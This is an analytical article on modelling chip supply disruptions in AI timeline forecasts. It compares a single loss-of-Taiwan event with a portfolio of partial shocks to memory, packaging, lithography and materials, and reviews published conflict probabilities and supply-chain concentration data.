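# Chip supply disruptions in AI timeline models: many correlated partial shocks or one loss of Taiwan

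## How a chip disruption enters an AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution over the dates when artificial intelligence might reach a stated capability, called the model's milestone. The milestone might be software that can take over all the coding at an AI company, or machines that outperform people at every task. Many timeline models depend on computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. A handful of firms, many of them in East Asia, do work in the chip supply chain that no one else can yet do. War, export controls, an earthquake or a fault in one factory can interrupt that supply chain.

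A modeller can treat chip supply disruptions as one rare catastrophe, usually the loss of Taiwan's chip production, or as a set of smaller and likelier shocks to memory, packaging, lithography and materials. The two treatments can give different forecasts even if all other assumptions are the same.

### Why forecasts run through compute

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts quantitative forecasting methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and extrapolation of measured trends. Surveys and markets collect people's judgements about dates, which don't show what each person assumed about chip supply. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) instead multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps in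 software, hardware and politics. A compute-centric model includes chips explicitly, so forecasters can use it to estimate how a halt in chip supply would change the timeline.

Compute is a practical starting point for a forecast. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical and can be counted. The compute used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures cited by Sarma and colleagues, and model performance has improved with it fairly predictably. A modeller can project that growth and estimate how much compute the milestone requires. Early models based the requirement on estimates of the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*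 (2025) bases it on the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

In these models, compute is used both to train the final system and to run the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled both uses and derived that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. When they used OpenAI's own projection, in which its compute grows more slowly after about 2028, the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. They call the scenario primarily illustrative, and their result rests on the contestable assumption that compute, not research labour,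 limits the search for better algorithms. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more chips. The AI Futures Project leaves that possibility open, and in most of its simulations the majority of progress comes from software. If that is right, a chip shortage would delay progress less than the proportional rule implies, but it would still cause some delay because experiments need chips too.

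The modeller usually gets a distribution of dates by running a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity (the growth of compute, the compute the milestone requires), calculates the resulting arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. A chip disruption can be added as one more random draw, so that it happens in only some of the runs.

### From wafer to data centre

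An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) follows one such chip through the supply chain.

Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of ultra-pure silicon. The fabrication plant coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it from a template called a mask. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Other equipment then etches the pattern, deposits new material, and cleans and inspects the wafer, layer after layer, using high-purity gases, chemicals and polishing materials. The process can take more than a thousand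 steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures that Marciniak reports. A shortage of one cheap chemical can hold up an expensive production line, because any replacement has to meet the same purity standard and go through a long qualification.

Chipmakers cut wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones. A logic die is of little use alone because a large model's numbers do not fit on it. They are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough that it doesn't have to wait. The amount of HBM per chip is growing: Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than double the 141 of its earlier H200, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research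 group that tracks the inputs to AI.

Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with many short connections. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Contract manufacturers then mount the finished package on a board, build the boards into servers, and ship the servers to a data centre. There, the servers still need switches, optical links, power and cooling before they can run.

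A surplus at one of these steps cannot make up for a shortage at another. A factory with twice the logic dies it needs but half the memory can finish only half its planned accelerators. The input that limits output is called the binding input, and it changes over time. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM after that. Logic had more slack, meaning that more of it could be lost before AI chip output fell, because phones and personal computers use most of the advanced wafers and AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for them.

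Inputs also differ in how quickly their loss affects production. A chip plant uses up photoresist every day, but an installed lithography machine keeps working as long as it has spare parts and service engineers, so a halt in ASML's deliveries would hold back new factories well before it held back existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that logic fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging about eight weeks before. Installation then takes between a few weeks and three months. A stoppage in wafer fabrication might therefore take four to seven months to reduce the amount of new compute coming online.

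### Stock and flow

A supply shock is an event outside the model's normal trend that temporarily cuts the supply of an input to AI chips. It reduces the flow of new chips but not the stock of chips already running in data centres, which AI companies can keep using to train models.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if installation takes a quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The stock had tripled within the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year.

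Suppose the stock were to triple again, from 20 million to 60 million, and a shock removed a quarter of the year's new chips. The stock would reach 50 million, about two months later than it otherwise would have. If the shock removed all the new chips, the stock would stay at 20 million and be a full year behind schedule, assuming growth then resumed at its old pace. A complete stop therefore leaves existing compute in place and delays growth by the length of the stop plus any time the factories need to recover. The pace of growth also matters, and it has slowed. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

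Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In a shortage, they could therefore also keep growing for a while by renting capacity that others had been using. They have less room to do this as their share rises.

All of this assumes that chips last. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives them one to three years, based partly on a comment by an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. Goedecke collects evidence that they last longer. Google says it still has eight-year-old processors of its own design in production use, and the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Both companies have an interest in long-lived hardware, but they are describing machines they run, which seems better evidence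 than an anonymous estimate. The dispute hardly matters for a shock of a few months, but it would matter a great deal in a stoppage of several years, because a stock of chips that wears out in two years would shrink badly before supply came back.

### Two ways to represent a shock

A supply shock has three parameters. Its hazard rate is the expected number of such events per year. Its size is the fraction of the input's supply that disappears, and its duration is the time until supply returns to its earlier trend, which may be long after the factory reopens. For rare events, the hazard rate is close to the yearly probability (a 3% chance per year corresponds to a rate of 0.0305), but small yearly chances add up over the life of a forecast. The chance of at least one event within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, at 3% a year, and 65% at 10% a year.

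The effect of a disruption depends on its size and duration, not just on the total supply lost. Losing all of an input for three months removes as much supply as losing a quarter of it for a year. Buyers might absorb much of the smaller, longer loss through inventories and slack, but nothing can make up for a complete stop for long.

A supply shock also differs from the slowdowns that timeline models already contain. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production among the reasons compute growth may slow, and Whitfill and colleagues work out the effects slower growth would have. Both describe a gradual change in the trend, whereas a shock interrupts the trend for a time. Trend extrapolation cannot predict such an interruption, as Sarma and colleagues note of discontinuities in general.

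A single-event model represents chip disruption as one rare, severe event. In a simple version, each simulated year has a 3% chance of losing Taiwan's chip production. If this happens, most advanced logic and CoWoS packaging disappear together, perhaps for years. Otherwise, chip supply follows its trend.

A portfolio model represents chip disruption as many partial shocks, each with its own probability, size and duration. A simple version, using round numbers for illustration, might have a 10% yearly chance of losing 30% of HBM supply for six months, and separate 10% chances of losing part of the world's packaging capacity, lithography supply and materials supply. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one shock in a given year is 34%, and the chance of five years without any is 12%. The portfolio model therefore produces frequent but survivable disruptions, whereas the single-event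 model produces long quiet periods with a small chance of disaster.

### Median, tail and what remains to settle

The median of a timeline distribution is the date by which the milestone has arrived in half of the simulated runs. Forecasters tend to quote it with the probability of arrival by another date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 compute-based forecast, as summarized in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had a median of 2052 for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, and a 15% chance of arrival by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

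The tail of a timeline forecast, here its improbable very late dates, can be extremely long. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a 10% chance that the full automation of coding arrives by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. His late date is more than fifty years after his median, while his early date is only five years before it. The model's own output put the late date at 2062, and he moved it to 2085 by judgement. The main reasons he gives for lengthening his forecast are unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data. A model of chip shocks would replace a little of that judgement with explicit assumptions that readers can inspect.

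A disaster can barely move a forecast's median while pushing its late tail back by many years, so a reader who looks only at the median could conclude that the disaster hardly matters. If a disaster hits 30 of 1,000 simulated runs at random and delays each by decades, the new median falls at about the old 52nd percentile. That shift is small because arrival dates are close together near the median. The new 90th percentile falls near the old 93rd, and in a distribution with a tail as long as Lifland's, those three points can span many years.

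The choice between the two models depends on three questions. The first is how shocks combine. If 30% of memory and 20% of packaging are missing in the same months, AI chip output may fall by 30%, because the scarcer input sets the limit, or by more. The second is how correlated the shocks are. Four independent shocks, each with a 10% chance per year, disrupt 34% of years, but if a single cause such as a war sets off all four, they disrupt only 10% of years and do far more damage in each. The third is how each model changes the median and tail of the distribution of arrival dates.

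## The loss of Taiwan in published forecasts and expert judgement

Forecasters have mainly either included the loss of Taiwan as a single factor or projected compute along its trend and assumed that nothing interrupts it. Both methods leave the reader to guess how long a disruption would last and how far it would delay the milestone.

### War as a yes-or-no factor

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, will arrive by 2043. They multiply ten conditional probabilities and account for war with just one of them, a 70% chance that war doesn't delay transformative AGI past the deadline. They derive the 70% from a 40% chance that severe war breaks out by 2042, given that the world is on course for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war delays it beyond 2042, which together give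 a 30% chance of derailment. A nuclear war between great powers would also count, but they consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan the most likely case.

The 70% factor cuts the final probability by three-tenths, whatever the other nine factors are. Without it the answer would be just under 0.6%. The factor records only whether the milestone misses one deadline, so it leaves out the size of the loss, its duration and the pace of recovery. A war that delays the milestone by three years changes nothing in the calculation if the milestone would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If it would have arrived in 2041, a three-year delay counts the same as a thirty-year delay, because both miss the deadline. A forecaster interested in 2035 cannot reuse the 70% either, because it combines the date of the war, its severity and the expected date of the milestone in one number.

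In an online discussion of the forecast, a reader pointed out that Samsung seemed to be about one chip generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its best processors. The forecasters replied that transformative AGI remains feasible without TSMC, but that losing the company would probably delay it by a handful of years. Nvidia would first have to bid for capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would have to work out which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers would then adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process, make new masks, start production and fix the early defects. Even after that, someone would have to build factories for TSMC's other customers before Nvidia could return to its old volumes.

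A timeline model can use a delay of a handful of years, but the reply then converted it back into a yes-or-no answer. If the milestone is likely to fall in the last five or ten years before 2043, it said, a delay of a few years might have an even chance of pushing it past the deadline. That chance depends heavily on the window. A three-year delay moves 30% of the possible dates past the deadline if they are spread evenly over the last ten years, and 60% if they are spread evenly over the last five.

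Recovery would also depend on when the war came. They doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple in 2023 for the remaining capacity, since Apple was making about $10 billion of profit a month. In 2035, they suggested, a much larger Nvidia might already be filling both TSMC's and Samsung's factories and have nowhere to move its orders. AI chip designers can now outbid phone makers for advanced wafers, so the first worry soon became outdated and the second has grown more serious.

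### Forecasts that assume the supply holds

Other compute-based models have no factor for war. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of compute. It gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050 if current trends continue, but Epoch AI cautions that this is not its all-things-considered view.

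The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model may leave out shocks of this kind. It argues that forecasters should then flag the omission clearly and estimate how likely the shocks are, but that they generally do neither. It also criticizes AI forecasts that do include a conflict over Taiwan for making AI the cause. In the scenario AI 2027, China contemplates an invasion or blockade only because of the American lead in compute. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI development. China could instead act for reasons unrelated to AI, years before either government takes AGI seriously.

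Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected in the comments that the post made his and Eli Lifland's timelines look longer than they were. The post now attributes dates in the 2030s to only some of the forecasters. This matters because an earlier milestone leaves less time for a war to come first. The post acknowledges that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight.

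At least one published forecast flags that it omits supply disruptions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, states beneath its headline chart that it assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and "no significant supply chain disruptions". It also gives an all-things-considered forecast that allows for outside influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. The extra two or three years cover everything outside the models, and Lifland later explained them as an instinctive allowance for unknown unknowns, so they are not an estimate of geopolitical risk alone.

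The complaint fits the later texts better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced the project's current model in December 2025. Its body allows for limits on chip production but does not mention Taiwan or a war. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, but did not tie it to any particular cause.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the project's forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. According to the update, earlier texts were unclear about this. The supplementary materials had implied that the forecasters were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite.

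That condition is the kind of flag the forum post wanted, although the example given is government intervention and the update doesn't mention chip shortages. The condition is also somewhat ambiguous, because if a war destroyed most advanced chip factories, progress might still be as fast as was technically feasible with the remaining chips. The natural reading is that the forecast excludes such a war, so anyone who wants to know when the milestone will actually arrive has to add the probability of a war and the delay it would cause. The revised model could help with the delay, because its makers can now use it to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A blockade could be modelled in much the same way.

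### The probability of a conflict

A conflict over Taiwan could take several forms, each affecting chip supply differently. In an invasion, fighting or sabotage could destroy the factories. In a blockade, China's military would close the island to shipping. The factories might survive, but they would run short of imported gases and spare parts and could not export what they made. In a quarantine, which would be milder, China's coast guard would stop and inspect some ships in the name of law enforcement and could let most trade through.

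The table lists forecasts for the first two and for a broader category of deadly conflict. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected the figures from 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from the public. The prices from Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, come from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. The last column gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each estimate. For this conversion, "by 2030" means before the start of 2030, and the period for the Manifold prices begins at the start of 2026, about when the post quoted them.

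| Event | Forecaster and date | Estimate | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with 100 or more deaths | Six superforecasters, July 2021 | 14% within five years | 3% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, May 2023 | 29% by 2030 | 5% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, May 2023 | 40% by 2035 | 4% |
| Blockade | Metaculus, May 2023 | 35% by 2030 | 6% |
| Blockade | Metaculus, May 2023 | 45% by 2035 | 5% |
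| Invasion | Manifold, about January 2026 | 22% by the end of 2027 | 12% |
| Invasion | Manifold, about January 2026 | 37% before 2030 | 11% |

The yearly chances differ by a factor of four, and the gap matters more the further away the milestone is. At 3% a year, the chance that a conflict comes first is about 6% for a milestone two years away and 17% for one six years away. At 11% a year, it is 21% and 50%. Forecasters with early medians therefore have some justification for ignoring Taiwan, at least at the lower rate. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can take over a company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which considerably shortened the time in which a conflict could come first.

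The Manifold prices are out of date. A price tied to a fixed deadline falls as the deadline approaches, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. At an unchanged yearly rate, the 22% for the end of 2027 would have fallen to about 14% by October 2026. The prices imply a risk of about 12% a year until the end of 2027 and about 10% a year over the next two years. This gives little support to the idea of a spike in 2027, the centenary of China's army and a date by which it reportedly hopes to be ready for a war over Taiwan. The post's author thought 22% a little high and had bet against it.

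Invasion and blockade need separate entries in a model, but a modeller can't just add their probabilities, because China might blockade the island first and invade later. The Metaculus figures for 2035 put the chance of at least one between 45%, if every invasion comes with a blockade, and 85%, if the two never occur together. The forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected have no entry for a quarantine. The closest is the forecasting firm Good Judgment's 17% estimate for claims of military or police weapon use between China and Taiwan during 2023, but such an incident could have happened without stopping any chip shipments.

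Expert surveys are harder to turn into probabilities, because the share of respondents who predict a conflict is not the probability of one. If every scholar put the risk at 10%, all of them would predict no conflict and the poll result would be zero. In polls over three years, 6%, 11% and 7% of international relations scholars predicted military conflict within the next year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried reading the average, 8%, as a yearly risk, which compounds to 34% over five years and 71% over fifteen. They also tried a reading based on the respondents' median confidence of seven out of ten, which implied a 30% risk every year, but dismissed that figure as irresponsibly high. They credited the scholars with correctly predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine by a margin of three to one, though that is only one correct prediction.

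Share prices offer a check on forecasts because investors have money at stake. In May 2023 TSMC traded at about 13 times its yearly earnings, too high a price for a company that investors expected to lose soon. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that the price ruled out only an invasion that was both imminent and likely. It was compatible with a substantial risk spread over a decade or more.

Their own 40% estimate for severe war started from lower figures, perhaps 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They say they raised these substantially because progress towards AGI would give rival states a motive to strike first. But if the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would already be 37%, so the adjustment is smaller than "substantially" suggests. Their reasoning still matters for a timeline model, because if war becomes more likely as the milestone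 approaches, a constant hazard rate puts too much of the risk in the early years and too little in the years just before the milestone.

### How long the loss would last

Estimates of severity vary even more widely. The forum post cites a report in which other firms need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from a discussion that world microprocessor production would be at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post doesn't give the assumptions behind either estimate, but they measure different things. A competitor could catch up with TSMC by learning to make equally good chips in one factory, but replacing TSMC's volume would take many more factories. The 20-month figure also makes sense only if Samsung, Intel and their suppliers keep working. For output to fall to early-2000s levels, the war would also have to stop the many chip plants outside Taiwan, or cut them off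 from the machines and materials they need.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders fall somewhere in between, with "many years" of drastically reduced supply in the original text and a handful of years of delay in the later discussion. They list ways the supply could fail. Taiwan's government, TSMC's employees, the United States or China might sabotage the factories, or the fighting might wreck them by accident. Engineers might refuse to work for an occupier. Imports of neon gas and machine parts might stop, or someone abroad might remotely disable the software the machines need. Even after a peaceful takeover, China might redirect the output to its own market, or uncertainty might stop investment in new plants. Fear of war alone could also stop that investment.

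These losses would last for very different lengths of time. A factory that has run out of gas can restart when deliveries resume, and software can be restored, but a demolished plant takes years to replace. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that few people hold. China could therefore capture an intact factory and still fail to run it well. Rebuilding elsewhere would go faster if those people escaped, so a modeller who assumes that the buildings are lost also has to decide what happens to the staff.

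The estimates also go out of date. A commenter on the post noted that the 20-month report dates from 2022, and that TSMC's factory in Arizona has since begun production, apparently ahead of schedule. Losing Taiwan would do less damage if more of the world's chip capacity were elsewhere, but how much less depends on whether capacity abroad grows faster than demand for AI chips.

A blockade might also end in a settlement in which the United States relaxes its export controls or gives China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. Production would then recover, but some of the chips would go to different buyers. That would count as a lasting loss in a model of when an American company reaches the milestone, and as a short interruption in a model of when anyone does.

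### No past case to calibrate on

Forecasters improve by comparing their probabilities with outcomes, but they have almost no outcomes to compare for the loss of Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders date an unofficial ceasefire across the Taiwan Strait to 1979, which gives 47 quiet years by 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened, adds one imaginary event and one imaginary quiet year to the record, which gives a yearly chance of one in 49, or 2%. The true figure could easily be higher. With a constant 6% chance a year, 47 quiet years would still occur roughly one time in 20. With a constant 11%, they would occur less than one time in 200, so anyone who accepts the market prices has to believe that the danger has risen well above its historical level. China's military build-up is a reason to believe this, but the quiet years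 can't show how far the danger has risen.

A few more years of peace will not decide between the estimates either. The superforecasters gave the conflict a 14% chance of happening in the five years to July 2026, and it did not happen. That outcome had a probability of 86% at their rate of 3% a year and 56% at 11% a year, so it favours the lower rate by only about three to two.

No modern economy has lost its main source of advanced processors, so there is no earlier case against which to check a forecast of a 20-month loss or a 15-year one. This uncertainty about severity multiplies the uncertainty about the probability of conflict. A 3% yearly chance of conflict gives a 26% chance within ten years, and with a 20-month stoppage the average loss is about five months. An 11% yearly chance gives 69%, and with a 15-year collapse the average loss is about ten years. Judgement can support the claim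 that the risk is too large to leave out of a model without saying so, but it isn't precise enough to show where in that range an estimate should be.

Forecasters could narrow the range by answering smaller questions, such as whether a blockade would last more than three months or whether the factories would survive an invasion. People who study shipping or chip production know something about these questions, even if they can't predict a war.

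### Partial shocks

None of these forecasts gives a shortage of memory, packaging, lithography or materials its own probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come closest by mentioning neon gas and machine parts, but only as ways an invasion could close the factories. They also include a separate 90% factor for avoiding derailment by a pandemic, partly because lockdowns, border closures and staff shortages can disrupt the chip supply chain. They note that COVID-19, which they call mild, did this. But the factor combines supply problems with recession and the deaths of researchers, and like the war factor it counts a disruption only if it delays the milestone past 2043. Their forecast therefore doesn't account for a shortage that causes a six-month delay and then ends.

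Lifland and Jurkovic exclude significant supply chain disruptions as a group, so their chart contains no estimate for any one of them. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, who contributed to the same project, thought trade policy deserved more attention. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), they point out that the United States imposed significant tariffs on foreign semiconductor suppliers the day before AI 2027 appeared. They took this as a sign that governments could play a much larger part than the scenario allowed, and they report that the AI 2027 team left such intervention out for the sake of the narrative. A tariff raises chip prices without destroying a factory, and a government can impose one far faster and with far less risk than it can start a war.

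## Which inputs are scarce and who supplies them

A portfolio model needs separate figures for memory, packaging, logic, lithography and materials. Supply-chain data show how much of each input AI chips use, who makes it, and how long a loss would take to affect the output of finished chips, but estimating the probability of a loss requires other sources.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

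### From chip sales to input shares

No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI calculated them by dividing the amount of each input that went into AI chips by the world's total supply. It began with the number of chips sold, inferred from company revenues and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the growth in their inventories, because unsold and half-finished chips use up wafers and memory too. It then converted the chip counts into amounts of each input. The number of logic wafers, for example, depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and how many of those work.

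TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced wafers (here, the 3- to 5-nanometre generations), so Epoch AI estimated total supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from them by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up to include other manufacturers. The result was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and 12% of that is about 400,000. For HBM, Epoch AI used market-size estimates from the memory maker Micron. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so the CoWoS total of about 600,000 wafers comes from outside estimates of monthly capacity.

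Supply also has to be counted over the period when it went into the chips. Because the lag is about 16 weeks for logic and eight for packaging, Epoch AI compared chips from 2025 with logic wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025, and moved the periods for packaging and HBM back eight weeks. The HBM market was growing fast, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 by Micron's figures, so the shift lowers the 2025 total to $31.6 billion. Without the shift, AI's share of HBM would look about a tenth smaller.

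Epoch AI gave each uncertain quantity, such as a wafer price or the length of a lag, a triangular distribution, in which probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one and falls in a straight line to the highest. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew every quantity independently and produced a median and a 90% interval for each share. Independent draws let errors cancel out, so if the analyst reports behind several inputs are wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

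Epoch AI also left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so it probably understates what those two companies used. It assumed that half of Nvidia's and AMD's unfinished chips were bare logic dies and half already had memory and packaging, because the companies don't report the split. Neither choice changes the main contrast, since AI's share of logic would be only 24% even if the true figure were double the estimate. The small share of HBM and CoWoS that goes to other users is much less certain, because it would halve if AI used 95% instead of 90%.

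### Why AI's share measures slack

When factories are running at full capacity and nobody holds stocks, AI chipmakers can replace a lost input only by taking it from other buyers. If AI chips use a share *a* of an input, slack is at most 1 − *a*, the share other buyers use. On the 2025 figures, that limit was 88% for advanced logic and less than 10% for HBM and CoWoS.

Real slack is smaller than the limit, because phone makers won't give up all their wafers and a production line for one generation of chips can't simply switch to another. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that within one generation, TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3), moving 5% of the wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, and moving 25% would yield about 700,000. The extra dies would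 still need memory and packaging, and they would take months to arrive.

HBM supply has some slack because memory makers build HBM from the same kind of wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, and can convert capacity between the two. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed wafers could meet only about a quarter of that demand. For the newer HBM4, the ratio approaches four, and they could meet about a fifth. The analysts expected device sales to fall by 10% to 15% and thought that memory makers had already planned for that.

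Price also affects whether anyone converts the wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM used to earn much better margins than ordinary DRAM, but rising DRAM prices had erased that advantage by early 2026. Buyers who wanted more HBM would have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory.

Accelerators can take a high share of an input that isn't scarce, though. They would be almost the only use for HBM even in a glut, when idle factories would provide another kind of slack. Memory makers held 31 weeks of inventory in early 2023, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and stocks returned to normal by 2024. A modeller also needs prices, order books and factory utilisation to tell whether an input is scarce in a given year.

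### Concentration by firm and by country

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared supplier concentration across steps of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM scores 4,174, CoWoS 8,100 and EUV lithography about 10,000. Akimitsu gives no score for advanced logic, but states that 92% of its fabrication is in Taiwan.

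The HBM score matches Counterpoint Research's market shares for the third quarter of 2025, when SK Hynix had 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The score can change quickly. Introl's *HBM evolution* (2025) gives SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21% and Samsung 17% for the second quarter, which would produce a score of 4,574.

The CoWoS score is TSMC's 90% share squared. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that the data do not list separately, so 8,100 is a lower bound, but the true score could be at most 8,200, even if a single firm had the other 10%. A larger uncertainty is how to define the market, which is clear for EUV machines, where ASML has a monopoly, but not for CoWoS. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor, and that Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's rival technique, EMIB, to different degrees. A score for all packaging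 that can join HBM to a processor would probably be lower.

The 92% figure for logic needs more caution. Akimitsu presents it as a 2025 market figure but cites a 2021 report, which predates production at TSMC's factory in Arizona. The 92% also measures something different from Epoch AI's 90%, which is TSMC's share of advanced wafers wherever it makes them. A blockade would cut off the plants in Taiwan but leave Arizona running, while a flaw in TSMC's manufacturing process or an attack on its computer systems might affect both.

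HBM supply looks much more concentrated by country than by firm. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the 2025 shares give Korean companies 79% of the market and a country concentration score of 6,682, compared with 4,174 by firm. The country score is based on where companies have their headquarters, not their factories. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) describes production as concentrated in a handful of facilities in East Asia. A modeller needs to measure concentration by both headquarters and factory location, because an export ban affects companies under one government, while an earthquake or blockade affects factories in one place.

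Nvidia's newest accelerators may depend even more on the two Korean HBM suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, than the market shares suggest. Nvidia wants HBM4 to transfer data at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Micron, the third supplier, was behind the Korean firms in achieving this.

Akimitsu gives only country scores for minerals. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, 87% of its silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten. Gallium scores 9,804, close to the maximum, but accounts for very little of a chip's cost. If a material makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises that cost by only 0.1%. Losing the material altogether can still stop production, so a modeller should represent that loss as a missing quantity rather than a higher price.

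The gallium score could exaggerate the danger to AI accelerators. Gallium mostly goes into power electronics and optical components, not into the silicon logic die. Refiners can also add supply without a new mine by recovering gallium from the ore they already process into aluminium. One assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing aluminium and zinc processing at five times current production. Tungsten, which chipmakers use for tiny electrical contacts, is harder to replace because its known substitutes only reduce the amount needed.

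A portfolio model can use supplier concentration to estimate the size of a shock, but not its hazard rate (how often it might happen). For example, losing ASML would remove all new EUV machines, and losing SK Hynix would remove a little over half of HBM supply.

### Wafers and memory in 2026

The 12% share for logic soon became outdated, because in 2026 all the main families of AI accelerator were moving to N3, which had mostly served phones and personal computers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That leaves slack of at most about 40% in 2026 and 14% in 2027.

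AI's share of logic did not rise fivefold in a year, because the two estimates measure different things. The 12% covers accelerators from four designers across the 3- to 5-nanometre generations. The 60% covers only N3, and includes the general-purpose processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. Both estimates also rest on modelling, and SemiAnalysis sells access to its model. AI's share still clearly rose, since accelerators had moved onto production lines that were already full. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. They thought it would be unable to meet demand for two years because it first had to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines.

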